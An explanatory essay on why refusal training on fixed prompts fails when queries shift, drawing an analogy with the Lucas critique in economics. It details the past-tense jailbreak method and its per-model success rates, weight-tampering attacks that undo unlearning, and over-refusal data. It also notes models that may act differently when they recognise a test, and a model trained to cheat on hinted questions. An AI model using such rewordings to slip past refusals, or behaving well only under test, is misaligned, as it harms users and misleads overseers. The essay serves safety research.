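# Why safety training on a fixed set of prompts fails when the queries change

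## What safety fine-tuning trains, and what a fixed set of prompts leaves undecided

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model so that it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves as its developers intend. This training tends to work on the prompts it covers. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning blocks more than 95% of unsafe prompts on standard benchmarks. But a model may refuse a request in the wording used in training and then grant the same request when it is reworded, made in another setting, or made by someone who has studied the defence. Much of the reason is what the training procedure scores.

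### From pretraining to refusals

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. The pretrained model will continue harmful text as readily as harmless text. Developers then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts, write or select a good answer to each, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates the answers, people mark which ones they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. In both methods, someone chooses the prompts. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and so influence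 the model's internal workings only indirectly.

Refusal training is safety fine-tuning that pairs harmful requests with refusals. A model that saw nothing else could simply learn to refuse everything, so developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to minimise as

α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers).

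The loss grows as the model gives the target answer less probability, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get.

### Two rules with the same score

Let P be the prompt distribution in training: the range of prompts, with how often each kind occurs. Write ℓ(f, x) for the loss of model f on prompt x. Training looks for a model with a low average loss,

L(f, P) = Σ P(x) ℓ(f, x),

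where the sum runs over all prompts. After release the prompts come from some other distribution Q, and the number that matters is L(f, Q). The difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, give the homely case of a spam filter that learns from a work mailbox and then moves to a personal one, where it may take ordinary private mail for spam.

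Suppose a model's loss is 1 for every harmful request it answers and 0 for every one it refuses. Real training uses a smoother loss, but an evaluator would report this count. The developers train on 1,000 harmful requests, all phrased as direct instructions. The model could learn to refuse all harmful requests (Rule A) or only those phrased as direct instructions (Rule B). Both rules refuse all 1,000, so both have an average loss of zero, and no amount of extra training or testing on direct requests would favour A. If 400 of the next 1,000 harmful requests are reworded so that they are no longer direct instructions, Rule A still refuses all 1,000, but Rule B answers the 400 reworded ones.

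Directness is a surface cue here because it is correlated with harmful requests in the training data but does not make them harmful. In economics terms, B relies on a reduced-form relation, which fits the observed data but may not hold once the process producing the data changes, while A relies on a structural relation, which still holds when requests are reworded.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on P. They retrained systems for image recognition, medical prediction and language tasks, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests for particular weaknesses. The paper distinguishes such ties from a worse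 situation, in which the cue improves the score. For instance, photographs of skin lesions sometimes include ink marks that a doctor made around a suspicious spot, and a model that uses the ink will score better than one that uses only the skin. The same could happen in refusal training. Real models classify harm imperfectly, so a cue that happens to sort the hard cases correctly would lower the training loss, and B would then score better than any version of A that training could reach.

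### How large the gap can be

There is a general limit on how much worse a model can do after a shift. It depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is 0 when P and Q are the same and 1 when no prompt can occur under both. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the right response to a given prompt does not change, then

L(f, Q) ≤ L(f, P) + TV(P, Q).

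The proof starts from the difference L(f, Q) − L(f, P), which equals Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) ℓ(f, x). Prompts that are rarer under Q than under P contribute zero or less, so dropping them cannot make the sum smaller. The loss on each remaining prompt is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total extra probability that Q gives those prompts. That total is TV(P, Q), because the probability Q adds to some prompts equals the probability it removes from others.

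In the example, reworded requests have probability 0 under P and 0.4 under Q, while the total probability of direct requests falls from 1 to 0.6. If the direct requests keep their relative frequencies, the absolute differences add up to 0.8, and half of that is 0.4. Rule B's average loss rises from 0 to 0.4, the most the bound allows. Rule A has the same P and Q, and therefore the same bound, but its average loss stays at 0.

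*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) traces the simplest form of this bound to Ben-David and colleagues (2010) and derives a tighter version that includes the factor of one half. The paper's interpretation of the bound fits rule B well. Where Q puts probability on cases that P lacks, training does not control what the model does, so a guarantee has to assume that the model is always wrong there. The paper also calls the bound pessimistic because it ignores any regularity in the rules that a real learner would adopt.

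For language models, the bound is extremely pessimistic. If P is the literal list of training prompts, almost every later prompt is missing from it, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows total failure. Models do not fail totally, so something other than the training score must make good behaviour carry over to new prompts.

### What settles the choice between the rules

Many solutions fit any set of data, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses the standard term inductive biases for whatever makes a learner favour some of them over others. Pretraining and the training method can both supply such biases, and only these biases decide between A and B.

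Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give one formal account of how the choice might go, using singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Compare a simple rule with a complex one after n training examples. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple rule is roughly

(difference in complexity) × log n − (extra loss of the simple rule) × n.

While n is small, Bayesian inference can favor a simple rule that fits slightly worse, but n grows faster than log n, so it eventually favors the more accurate rule. On P, however, rules A and B fit equally well, so the second term is zero and the preference for the simpler rule only grows with more data of the same kind. This result applies to Bayesian inference, which ordinary training only partly resembles, and it doesn't establish which rule is simpler. Rule A may well be simpler for a model that already has a broad concept of harm from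 pretraining.

Over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, is evidence that real refusal training picks up surface cues. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the common example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. Xue and colleagues had a language model remove only the harmful content from each harmful training request, then checked whether a Llama 3 model refused the harmless remainder. Before refusal training, it refused 3.63% of these requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100%, as expected, because a model can fit such data perfectly by refusing everything. The rate was still 71.37% when the training also included harmless requests and weighted them heavily (α = 0.2). Even loose paraphrases that dropped several details of the original drew refusals 45.38% of the time.

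The choice of harmless requests in the training mattered more than their number. With about 22,000 general-purpose instructions in the mix, the model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.99% when the mix instead had 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones. However, the 248 requests also raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse on one benchmark, from 1.36% to 7.95%. They help because the cue no longer reliably predicts refusal within P, so a rule that relies on the cue scores worse than one that relies on harm.

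### Suppression and removal

Rules A and B differ in when the model refuses, which is a separate matter from whether it keeps the capability behind the refused answer. Surface suppression is training that stops a behaviour on the trained prompts while leaving the underlying capability or tendency in place. Developers often want this for refusals, because some of the chemistry a model should withhold from a poisoner is chemistry it should teach a student. But the model can still give the harmful answer if the refusal fails to trigger, and its replies to prompts from P cannot show whether the training suppressed the capability or removed it.

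To tell the two apart, researchers have to test whether the model still uses the supposedly lost knowledge in some other task, examine its internal activations, or measure how quickly the behaviour returns under further training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied these tests in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained small models on an artificial language with layered grammar rules, so they knew exactly what there was to forget, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half of the rules. The models soon almost stopped producing text that used the omitted rules. Yet given a passage written with those rules, they still predicted the next word nearly as well as is theoretically possible, and their internal representations of the omitted and retained rules stayed almost identical. Those representations decayed only after orders of magnitude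 more training, in a pattern that matches accumulated random noise in the weight updates.

Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a model that they pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. French vanished from its output in fewer than 100 steps. For a while afterwards, the model recovered French at once when French text returned to the training data, but relearning later became much harder. The models in these experiments were small and learned from narrowed data, and none of them learned to refuse requests. The experiments do show that a behaviour can disappear from a model's output long before the model loses the knowledge behind it.

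The speed at which a model relearns removed knowledge should be compared with the speed at which a model that never had the knowledge learns it, since both would learn it from enough examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a model whose pretraining data left the subject out to judge a method that confines unwanted knowledge to removable weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods for making a model unlearn hazardous biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports work by O'Brien and colleagues in which models with filtered pretraining data still resisted after 10,000 steps. The models and retraining data differed, so the step counts are not precisely comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that unlearning a subject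 differs in kind from never having learned it.

Tendencies, like knowledge, can return after training suppresses them. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, then tried to train the cheating out. Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate at which hints flipped correct answers from 70.3% to 5.9%, but they conclude that this method often suppresses a behaviour only shallowly and leaves it easy to reactivate. In a smaller model, however, where the cue was known and the training could target it, supervised fine-tuning withstood heavy retraining on cheating examples better than their own more elaborate method.

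### Four ways in which queries change

Natural rewording is the mildest shift. People make the same request in another language, at greater length or in the past tense, without trying to get around the defence. What D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation can test for this. The evaluator writes several versions of one request with the same meaning and checks whether the response changes. Because the harm is the same in every version, a changed response suggests that the model is relying on a surface cue.

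The setting can change even when the wording of requests does not. A model whose safety fine-tuning consisted of chat may later work in an agentic setting, where it takes actions with tools instead of only answering, and where a harmful option may come up in the middle of an innocent task. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, argues that sorting queries into inside and outside the training distribution is too coarse, because it matters how far outside they fall and in which respect. It proposes training on more kinds of decisions and varying the irrelevant details around them more widely. The proposal is plausible, but the essay offers no alignment experiment of its own.

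An adaptive attacker chooses queries after studying the defence, so Q now depends on the model. An attacker who has worked out rule B will reword every request, so the distance between P and Q becomes 1 and B fails every time. Averages are also much less informative, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt gets a harmful answer.

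Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this measure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts, the number used in one study they examine. They also sampled 50 answers from a Llama 2 model to each of 160 unaltered requests, at a setting that makes its output more random. The success rate was 83% without any jailbreak, though they note that many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Errors in judging the answers also affect the measured rate. In their worked example, two systems both comply half the time, but their measured rates are 60% and 46%, even though the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each.

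The bound doesn't cover attacks that alter a model's weights or internal activations. These change f as well as Q, so a low loss for the original model guarantees nothing about the altered one. Che and colleagues compared such attacks with prompt-based ones, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 70% correctly. The unlearning method that scored best overall reduced this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The strongest of five prompt-based attacks raised accuracy only to 28%, while the strongest attack on the weights or activations raised it to 66%. A developer who tested only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Prompt tests can give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because nobody can search all possible prompts. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks did better than the prompt attacks they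 tried, and they propose using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve.

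## The Lucas critique and the difference between reduced-form and structural models

A rule that refuses only direct requests can fit its training data perfectly and fail once people phrase their requests differently. Economists argued over a similar failure in the 1970s, when governments were using large statistical models to choose policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such a model could forecast well for years and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy, because people would respond to the policy by changing the behaviour that the model summarised. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Ljungqvist's *Lucas Critique* (2018) gives a classic example, in which economists saw that inflation and unemployment had tended to move in opposite directions and wrongly inferred that governments could exploit this as a lasting trade-off.

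### Earlier versions of the idea

Lucas wrote that earlier economists, particularly Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, had anticipated most of his argument. The idea also goes back to Ragnar Frisch, who wrote a memorandum in 1938 on what he called autonomy. A comment in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes Frisch's concept as a feature of the economy, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change.

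Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, took the term "autonomy" from Frisch and explained it with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. The relation is good enough for driving on that road, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. It has little autonomy because it holds only while many other relations also hold. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the others. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which changes the researcher is considering.

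Haavelmo also explained why a relation that fits data from one period can fail in the next. A factor may have a large potential influence on an outcome but no factual influence in a particular set of data, because it hardly varied during that period. Researchers find that a simpler relation fits and drop the factor, which removes the part of their theory that would have explained why the relation later broke down. Phrasing was such a factor in the refusal example, where every harmful request in training was a direct instruction.

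### Why a new policy changes the model

The models that Lucas criticised had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, b, εₜ).

In this equation, y is the state of the economy, x is government policy and other outside influences, ε is random shocks, and b is the set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, they inserted the planned values of x and ran the equations forward. This works only if F and b stay the same whatever policy the government chooses.

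Lucas objected that F and b summarise people's decisions, and that sensible decisions depend on expectations. For example, how much of a tax cut a household spends depends on whether it expects the cut to last. If the government changes the rule by which it sets taxes, households have reason to expect different taxes in future, and their spending changes too. If λ denotes the parameters of the government's rule, then b is a function of λ, and a change in λ affects the economy directly, through x, and indirectly, through b(λ). The standard procedure left out the indirect effect.

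The Lucas critique holds even if economists know the exact value of b under the old policy, because the value under the new policy is different. More data from the old policy would only make the estimate of the old value more precise.

The models could still forecast well, because b(λ) stays the same as long as λ does. A model fitted to recent data will probably do well next quarter whether or not it would stay accurate after a change of policy, so its success is no evidence that it can predict the effects of an untried policy. Lucas added that forecasters kept their models accurate by constantly adjusting them. They rarely used data from before 1947, re-estimated equations often, and shifted an equation's constant when its recent errors all went the same way. This lets a model follow a slow drift in b without explaining it. Lucas concluded that simulations with these models could "provide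 no useful information as to the actual consequences of alternative economic policies".

His simplest example is household spending. Suppose households spend in proportion to the income they expect to last, and estimate that income from a weighted average of past incomes. An economist can then predict their spending accurately from past income. If the government announces a permanent supplement, households that believe the announcement raise their spending by the full amount at once. The fitted equation predicts a smaller rise, because it was fitted to income changes that didn't always last. If the weights in the average fall by 40% for each year further back, and households value next year's income at 95% of this year's, the equation predicts only 43% of the true increase in the first year. The prediction catches up later if the supplement is constant, but generally stays wrong if the supplement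 keeps growing.

### The Phillips curve example

A Phillips curve is a relation between higher inflation and lower unemployment or higher output. Lucas described a simple model economy whose data show such a curve, even though its government cannot use it to raise output permanently.

Producers sell the same good in many separate markets. Each producer sees the price in one market but not the general price level, and wants to produce more only if that price is high relative to prices elsewhere. In logarithms, the price in market i is

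pᵢ = p + zᵢ,

where p is the general price level and zᵢ is a local difference. Producers expect the general level to be p̄. The actual level varies around p̄ with variance σ², and the local differences vary around zero with variance τ². Both follow normal distributions.

A producer who sees a price above p̄ has to guess how much of the surprise is local. The best guess is the share

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

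which is the local part of the total variance. Let β be the amount by which a producer raises output for each unit by which the price seems high relative to the general level. Output in market i then differs from its trend by θβ(pᵢ − p̄). Over many markets the local differences cancel out, so output in the whole economy differs from trend by

θβ(p − p̄).

Everyone knows last year's prices, so p − p̄ is actual inflation minus expected inflation. Output responds only to unexpected inflation.

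Take β = 1 and τ² = σ² = 1, which makes θ equal to 0.5, and let inflation average 2%, as producers expect. Then

output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − 2) = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

Suppose an economist plots output against inflation and finds a line with a slope of 0.5. The line implies that raising average inflation from 2% to 6% will add 2% to output. This happens in the first year if the rise takes producers by surprise. Once they expect 6%, however, the line shifts to 0.5 × (inflation − 6), with the same slope, and output returns on average to its trend. Lucas thought the Phillips curves of his day had failed in this way, roughly forecasting the first phase of the inflation then under way but missing the unfavourable shift that followed.

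The new policy may also make inflation more erratic. If σ² rises to 3, θ falls to 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. A price surprise is now more likely to reflect general inflation, so producers respond less to it, and even unexpected inflation has only half its former effect on output.

Adding past inflation to the equation does not help. Suppose half of each year's inflation carries over into the next. The fitted equation then has a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.25 on last year's. The usual calculation adds these coefficients, which gives a long-run trade-off of 0.25, but the true trade-off is zero.

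### The tax credit example

Lucas used the investment tax credit to see how large the error might be in practice. The credit lets firms subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies with a model that treated every tax change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession is supposed to be temporary, so that firms invest sooner.

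The difference is easiest to see in the cost of using a machine for one year. These figures use Lucas's interest rate of 14% and depreciation rate of 15%, and leave out the tax on profits, which would scale all the savings equally. Without a credit, a firm buys a machine for 100 and has 85 worth of machine left a year later. With interest, the year's use costs 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent credit of 10% cuts the purchase price to 90, but it also cuts the machine's value a year later to 76.5, because anyone can then buy a new one for 90. The year's use now costs 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1, so the firm saves 2.9.

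If the credit lasts only this year, the firm buys the machine at 90 and still has 85 worth of machine at the end, so the year's use costs 17.6. The prospect of a future credit also makes buying without one less attractive. If there is a one in five chance that the credit will start next year, a machine bought today without it has an expected value of 83.3 at the end of the year and costs 30.7 to use. Switching the credit on therefore saves the firm 13.1, about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit. If the credit alternates between on and off every year, the factor is about 7.

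Since investment in this model rises in proportion to the saving, the standard method would understate the effect of a temporary credit by the same factors. These factors assume that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and Lucas expected the figure of 4.5 to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays. Ignoring expectations makes the policy look too weak here and too strong in the Phillips curve example, so the critique gives no general rule about the direction of the error.

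### Reduced-form and structural estimation

Reduced-form estimation fits a relation between observed quantities, such as the line with a slope of 0.5. Structural estimation tries to recover the things that produce the relation and that a new policy would leave alone. In the Phillips curve example these are β, the willingness of producers to raise output, and τ², the variation in local prices. An economist who knows both can insert the new average inflation and the new σ² and calculate the new line. (Many economists now use "reduced form" more loosely, for any regression without an explicit economic model behind it.)

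Structural estimation needs assumptions or evidence beyond the fitted relation. A slope of 0.5 could come from β = 1 and θ = 0.5 or from β = 2 and θ = 0.25. If inflation data put σ² at 1, then τ² is 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. If σ² then rises to 3, the slope falls to 0.25 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. An economist would need other evidence, such as data on how much prices differ between markets, to know which slope to expect. This is an instance of the identification problem. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, counts the analysis of that problem among the major contributions of twentieth-century econometrics. Rules A and B pose the same problem for refusal training.

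Some predictions require much less. Because producers respond only to surprises, raising expected inflation from 2% to 6% adds nothing to average output, whatever the values of β and τ². Weyl (2009), in *Slutsky meets Marschak*, credits Marschak with the advice to begin applied research by finding the smallest set of assumptions and data that a given prediction requires.

### How far the comparison with safety training goes

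In the analogy with safety training, the learned refusal rule corresponds to the fitted relation, the training prompts to the old regime, and the prompts that arrive after release to the new one.

Lucas's argument requires a relation that fits well under the old regime, and safety training usually provides one. It also requires that the fit depend on something that was constant in the old data but may change, such as expected inflation in the Phillips curve example. The over-refusal that Xue and colleagues measured suggests that refusal training can meet this second condition too.

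The remaining premise is that the new regime changes someone's decisions and so changes the relation. Whether this premise holds depends on why the prompts differ.

Often the prompts differ from those used in training for reasons unrelated to the training. Someone writes in Portuguese because they speak Portuguese, without knowing how the developer trained the model. The rule inside the model stays the same. This case is closer to Haavelmo's car being driven somewhere other than a flat, dry road than to anything in Lucas's paper. It is also easier to fix, because Portuguese speakers will not change languages in response if developers add Portuguese prompts to the training.

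Attackers who study the defence respond to it, as households and firms respond to government policy in Lucas's argument. Suppose a developer records 1,000 successful attacks, of which 900 use one kind of phrasing and 100 use another. The developer trains the model to refuse the common phrasing and therefore expects 100 successful attacks in the next period. If half of the 900 attackers switch to the other phrasing, there will be 550, and if they all switch, there will be 1,000. The forecast fails because the original counts, though accurate, depended on the old defence.

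A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It then takes the place of Lucas's households and firms, because its behaviour depends on which situation it appears to be in. Its good behaviour in tests is evidence of what it does when a prompt looks like a test, but may be poor evidence of what it does otherwise. Lucas thought that outsiders could predict people's responses to a policy only if both understood it the same way. Similarly, a developer can use a test to predict the model's behaviour in ordinary use only if the model cannot detect any difference between the two. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a particular model distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

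Lucas's argument requires an agent that responds to the policy, and in safety training only adaptive attackers and models that recognise tests are such agents. When the prompts simply differ from those used in training, the older and more general point about autonomy is enough to explain the failure.

The analogy is also imperfect because an econometric model describes what other people do, whereas a refusal rule is part of what the AI model itself does. The developer's test result is a closer counterpart, since developers treat a failure rate measured before release as a forecast of the rate afterwards. Economists also have a theory about where to look for stable relations, in people's preferences and in technology, but nobody has an equally well-developed theory of which features of a language model should stay stable when the prompts change.

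Developers have a large advantage over economists because they can run the same model on a million new prompts, while economists cannot replay the 1970s with a different central bank. Developers can therefore easily test what happens when only the prompts change. Such tests help less against attackers who have not yet seen the defence, or with a model that can distinguish tests from real use.

### What economists found when they tested the critique

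The critique does not specify how much a fitted relation will change. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, therefore treated the critique as a hypothesis to test. They pointed out that a reduced-form relation might survive a new policy if it was similar to the old one or if people kept forming expectations the same way. A structural model might fail because it misdescribed people's aims, constraints or expectations.

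Estrella and Fuhrer compared small models of the US economy, using data from 1966 to 1997. The backward-looking model predicted inflation and output mainly from their past values. The forward-looking models included expectations about the future, and economists had derived their equations from the decisions of households and firms, as Lucas's argument seemed to recommend. Estrella and Fuhrer checked whether the equations for inflation and output had changed when the Federal Reserve changed its methods in 1979 and 1982 and when Alan Greenspan became its chairman in 1987.

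The backward-looking model passed, with p-values from 0.19 to 0.66. A p-value is the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if nothing had changed. The simplest forward-looking model failed, with every p-value below one in ten million. A version that allowed its random errors to persist over time also failed, with p-values between 0.0015 and 0.049.

These results are less damaging to structural models than they first appear. The instability in the simplest forward-looking model came entirely from its constants, which reflect the average levels of inflation and output. The model also fitted so badly that a change in its slopes would have been hard to detect. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at an unknown date, the backward-looking model also failed, with a p-value of 0.019. They concluded that no model is strictly invariant to policy, and that economists should test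 every model for stability before using it to evaluate a policy.

The backward-looking model's success was still puzzling, since the Federal Reserve's behaviour had changed considerably. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, looked for an explanation in simulated economies where the critique holds by construction. People in these economies form expectations rationally, and the central bank adopts a new rule halfway through 240 quarters of data. Rudebusch fitted a backward-looking model to 5,000 simulated histories for each combination of economy and policy change, and ran a standard test for a break at the correct date. The test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Across the combinations, it detected the real change in a median of 6% of histories and at most 15.8%.

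The coefficients had changed, but not by much, partly because output in these economies responded only weakly to interest rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that response, the highest detection rate rose to 45.4%. He also left constants out of the equations, so the experiment could not detect shifts like the one that occurs when average inflation goes from 2% to 6% in the Phillips curve example. He cautions that a model that has been roughly stable under past policies may still be unsuitable for judging policies outside historical experience.

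Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that the problem lay in the tests. The usual test assumes that an equation's random errors are equally variable before and after the break, but a new policy can change their variability too. In their simulated economy, the central bank responds weakly to inflation at first and strongly later, and the standard deviation of the errors in the inflation equation falls from 1.55 to 0.65. With 82 quarters of data before the change and 61 after it, the usual test detected a break in the inflation equation in 9% of simulated histories and in the output equation in 3%. Correcting for the change in variability raised these rates to 45% and 17%. In actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the usual test found no break in either equation, whereas the corrected test found a break in both.

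The finding for the US data is a serious objection to the claim that the critique hardly matters in practice. The simulations are harder to compare because they made different assumptions about policy. Lubik and Surico assumed that the early central bank responded so weakly to inflation that many different paths for the economy were consistent with rational expectations. Rudebusch had excluded such cases by adjusting the estimated policy rules. When Lubik and Surico simulated a change between two stronger responses, their corrected test detected it in only 23% of histories for inflation and 16% for output. The disagreement is therefore partly about statistics and partly about how much policy changed around 1980.

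These studies give little reason to trust a model just because it is structural. Lubik and Surico themselves ask whether the structural models economists use for policy analysis are open to the Lucas critique, since many include a central bank that follows an ad hoc rule. Heckman calls the empirical record of the structural approach mixed at best, and notes that economic data have yielded few stable structural parameters.

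The same caution applies to safety training that developers describe as teaching a model values, reasons or a concept of harm. That description is a hypothesis about which behaviour will carry over, and developers have to test it on prompts that differ from the training prompts. Passing a small test is weak evidence. A model that answers 1% of reworded harmful requests has about a 37% chance of refusing all of them in a test of 100. Testers also need to vary the prompts in ways that matter for the intended use, because invariance to one change does not imply invariance to another. For example, a model that refuses the same harmful request in ten languages may still carry it out in an agentic setting.

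## Refusals that fail when a request is put in the past tense

In 2024, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past the refusal training of most leading models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model reword harmful requests as questions about what people did in the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1% of the direct requests. One past-tense rewording of each request raised the rate to 57%, and trying 20 rewordings raised it to 88%.

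### The experiment

The 100 requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories of harm, including malware, fraud, harassment and disinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote 20 rewordings of each. Andriushchenko and Flammarion left out other jailbreaking techniques because they wanted to expose a gap in generalization rather than build the strongest possible attack.

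GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and a rule-based judge then each assessed whether the answers were harmful. Llama 3 70B was told to count an answer as harmful only if it gave specific details. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4 in every column except the last.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts | Past tense, Llama 3 judge |
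|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

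Llama 3 8B did best, but it was also running with standing instructions to be safe, so its result doesn't reflect training alone. R2D2, a research model, did worst. Its developers had trained it against an automated attack that appends a suffix to the request, and that training evidently did not help against a change of tense. Similarly, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o was much more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the already known suffix attack, but less resistant to past-tense requests. By the Llama 3 judge, suffixes developed on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% to GPT-4o, while past-tense success rose from 47% to 65%.

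### What twenty attempts add

The 57% success rate on GPT-4o is an average over requests that differ greatly in how likely they are to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the chance of all 20 attempts on a request failing would be 0.43²⁰, or about 1 in 21 million, yet 12 of the 100 requests failed every time. If those 12 could never succeed and the other 88 were all equally easy, each attempt on one of the 88 would have a 65% chance. The real spread is probably more gradual. Some requests that seem resistant may just have a low chance of success on each attempt, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 100% on a different set of 50 requests with 100 attempts per request.

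The past-tense attack nearly always succeeded on requests involving malware, fraud and economic harm in most models, but it succeeded less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. If so, many of the refusals that survived the rewording may also have depended on a surface cue. The attack also worked less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event.

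Some of the rise could come from repetition rather than tense, since a model may eventually answer a direct request if someone keeps asking. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) repeated JailbreakBench requests without rewording them, although they used a different judge from the past-tense experiment. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 7% of the requests within 15 attempts and 11% within 80, so repetition explains little of its rise to 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 56% within 15 attempts, so its 74% in the past-tense experiment is weaker evidence that the tense mattered.

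### How harmful the answers were

Success rose under all three judges, but by different amounts. GPT-4o's final rate was 88% when judged by GPT-4, 65% by Llama 3 and 73% by the fixed rule. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 53%, 25% and 61%. The fixed rule is the least trustworthy of the three, since it counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as harmful, while the other two counted 1%. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 is harder to dismiss, but much of it may be because Llama 3 required specific details.

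Vague answers were most common with o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In summaries of this reasoning, the models often acknowledged that a request might be harmful but went on to answer because the question was historical. Many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that reasoning had made the answers less informative without making refusals much more common. A separate filter on incoming requests was also sensitive to tense, blocking 78% of the direct requests to these models but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

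Rewording can also change what the user is asking for. A request for a finished document may become a question about how people produced such documents, and a general answer to that question may do little harm. The high success rates therefore include both real failures to refuse and some answers that a careful person might also have given. Even by the Llama 3 judge's ratings, GPT-4o gave specific harmful details for about two-thirds of the requests.

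### Why the future tense is less effective

Future-tense requests succeeded less often than past-tense ones on every model in the table. The proportional difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the success rate was 53% in the past tense and 5% in the future tense. Both tenses depart from a direct request, so unfamiliar phrasing alone cannot explain why the past tense works so much better.

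Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses for why models refuse past-tense requests less often than future-tense ones. The training data for refusals may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones. Alternatively, models may treat questions about the future as more dangerous because someone could still act on the answer, while questions about the past look like history. Models could have learned that association in pretraining. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses, and the developers had not published their refusal data. The paper's appendix also prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, so readers can't use it to check how closely the two sets of rewordings matched.

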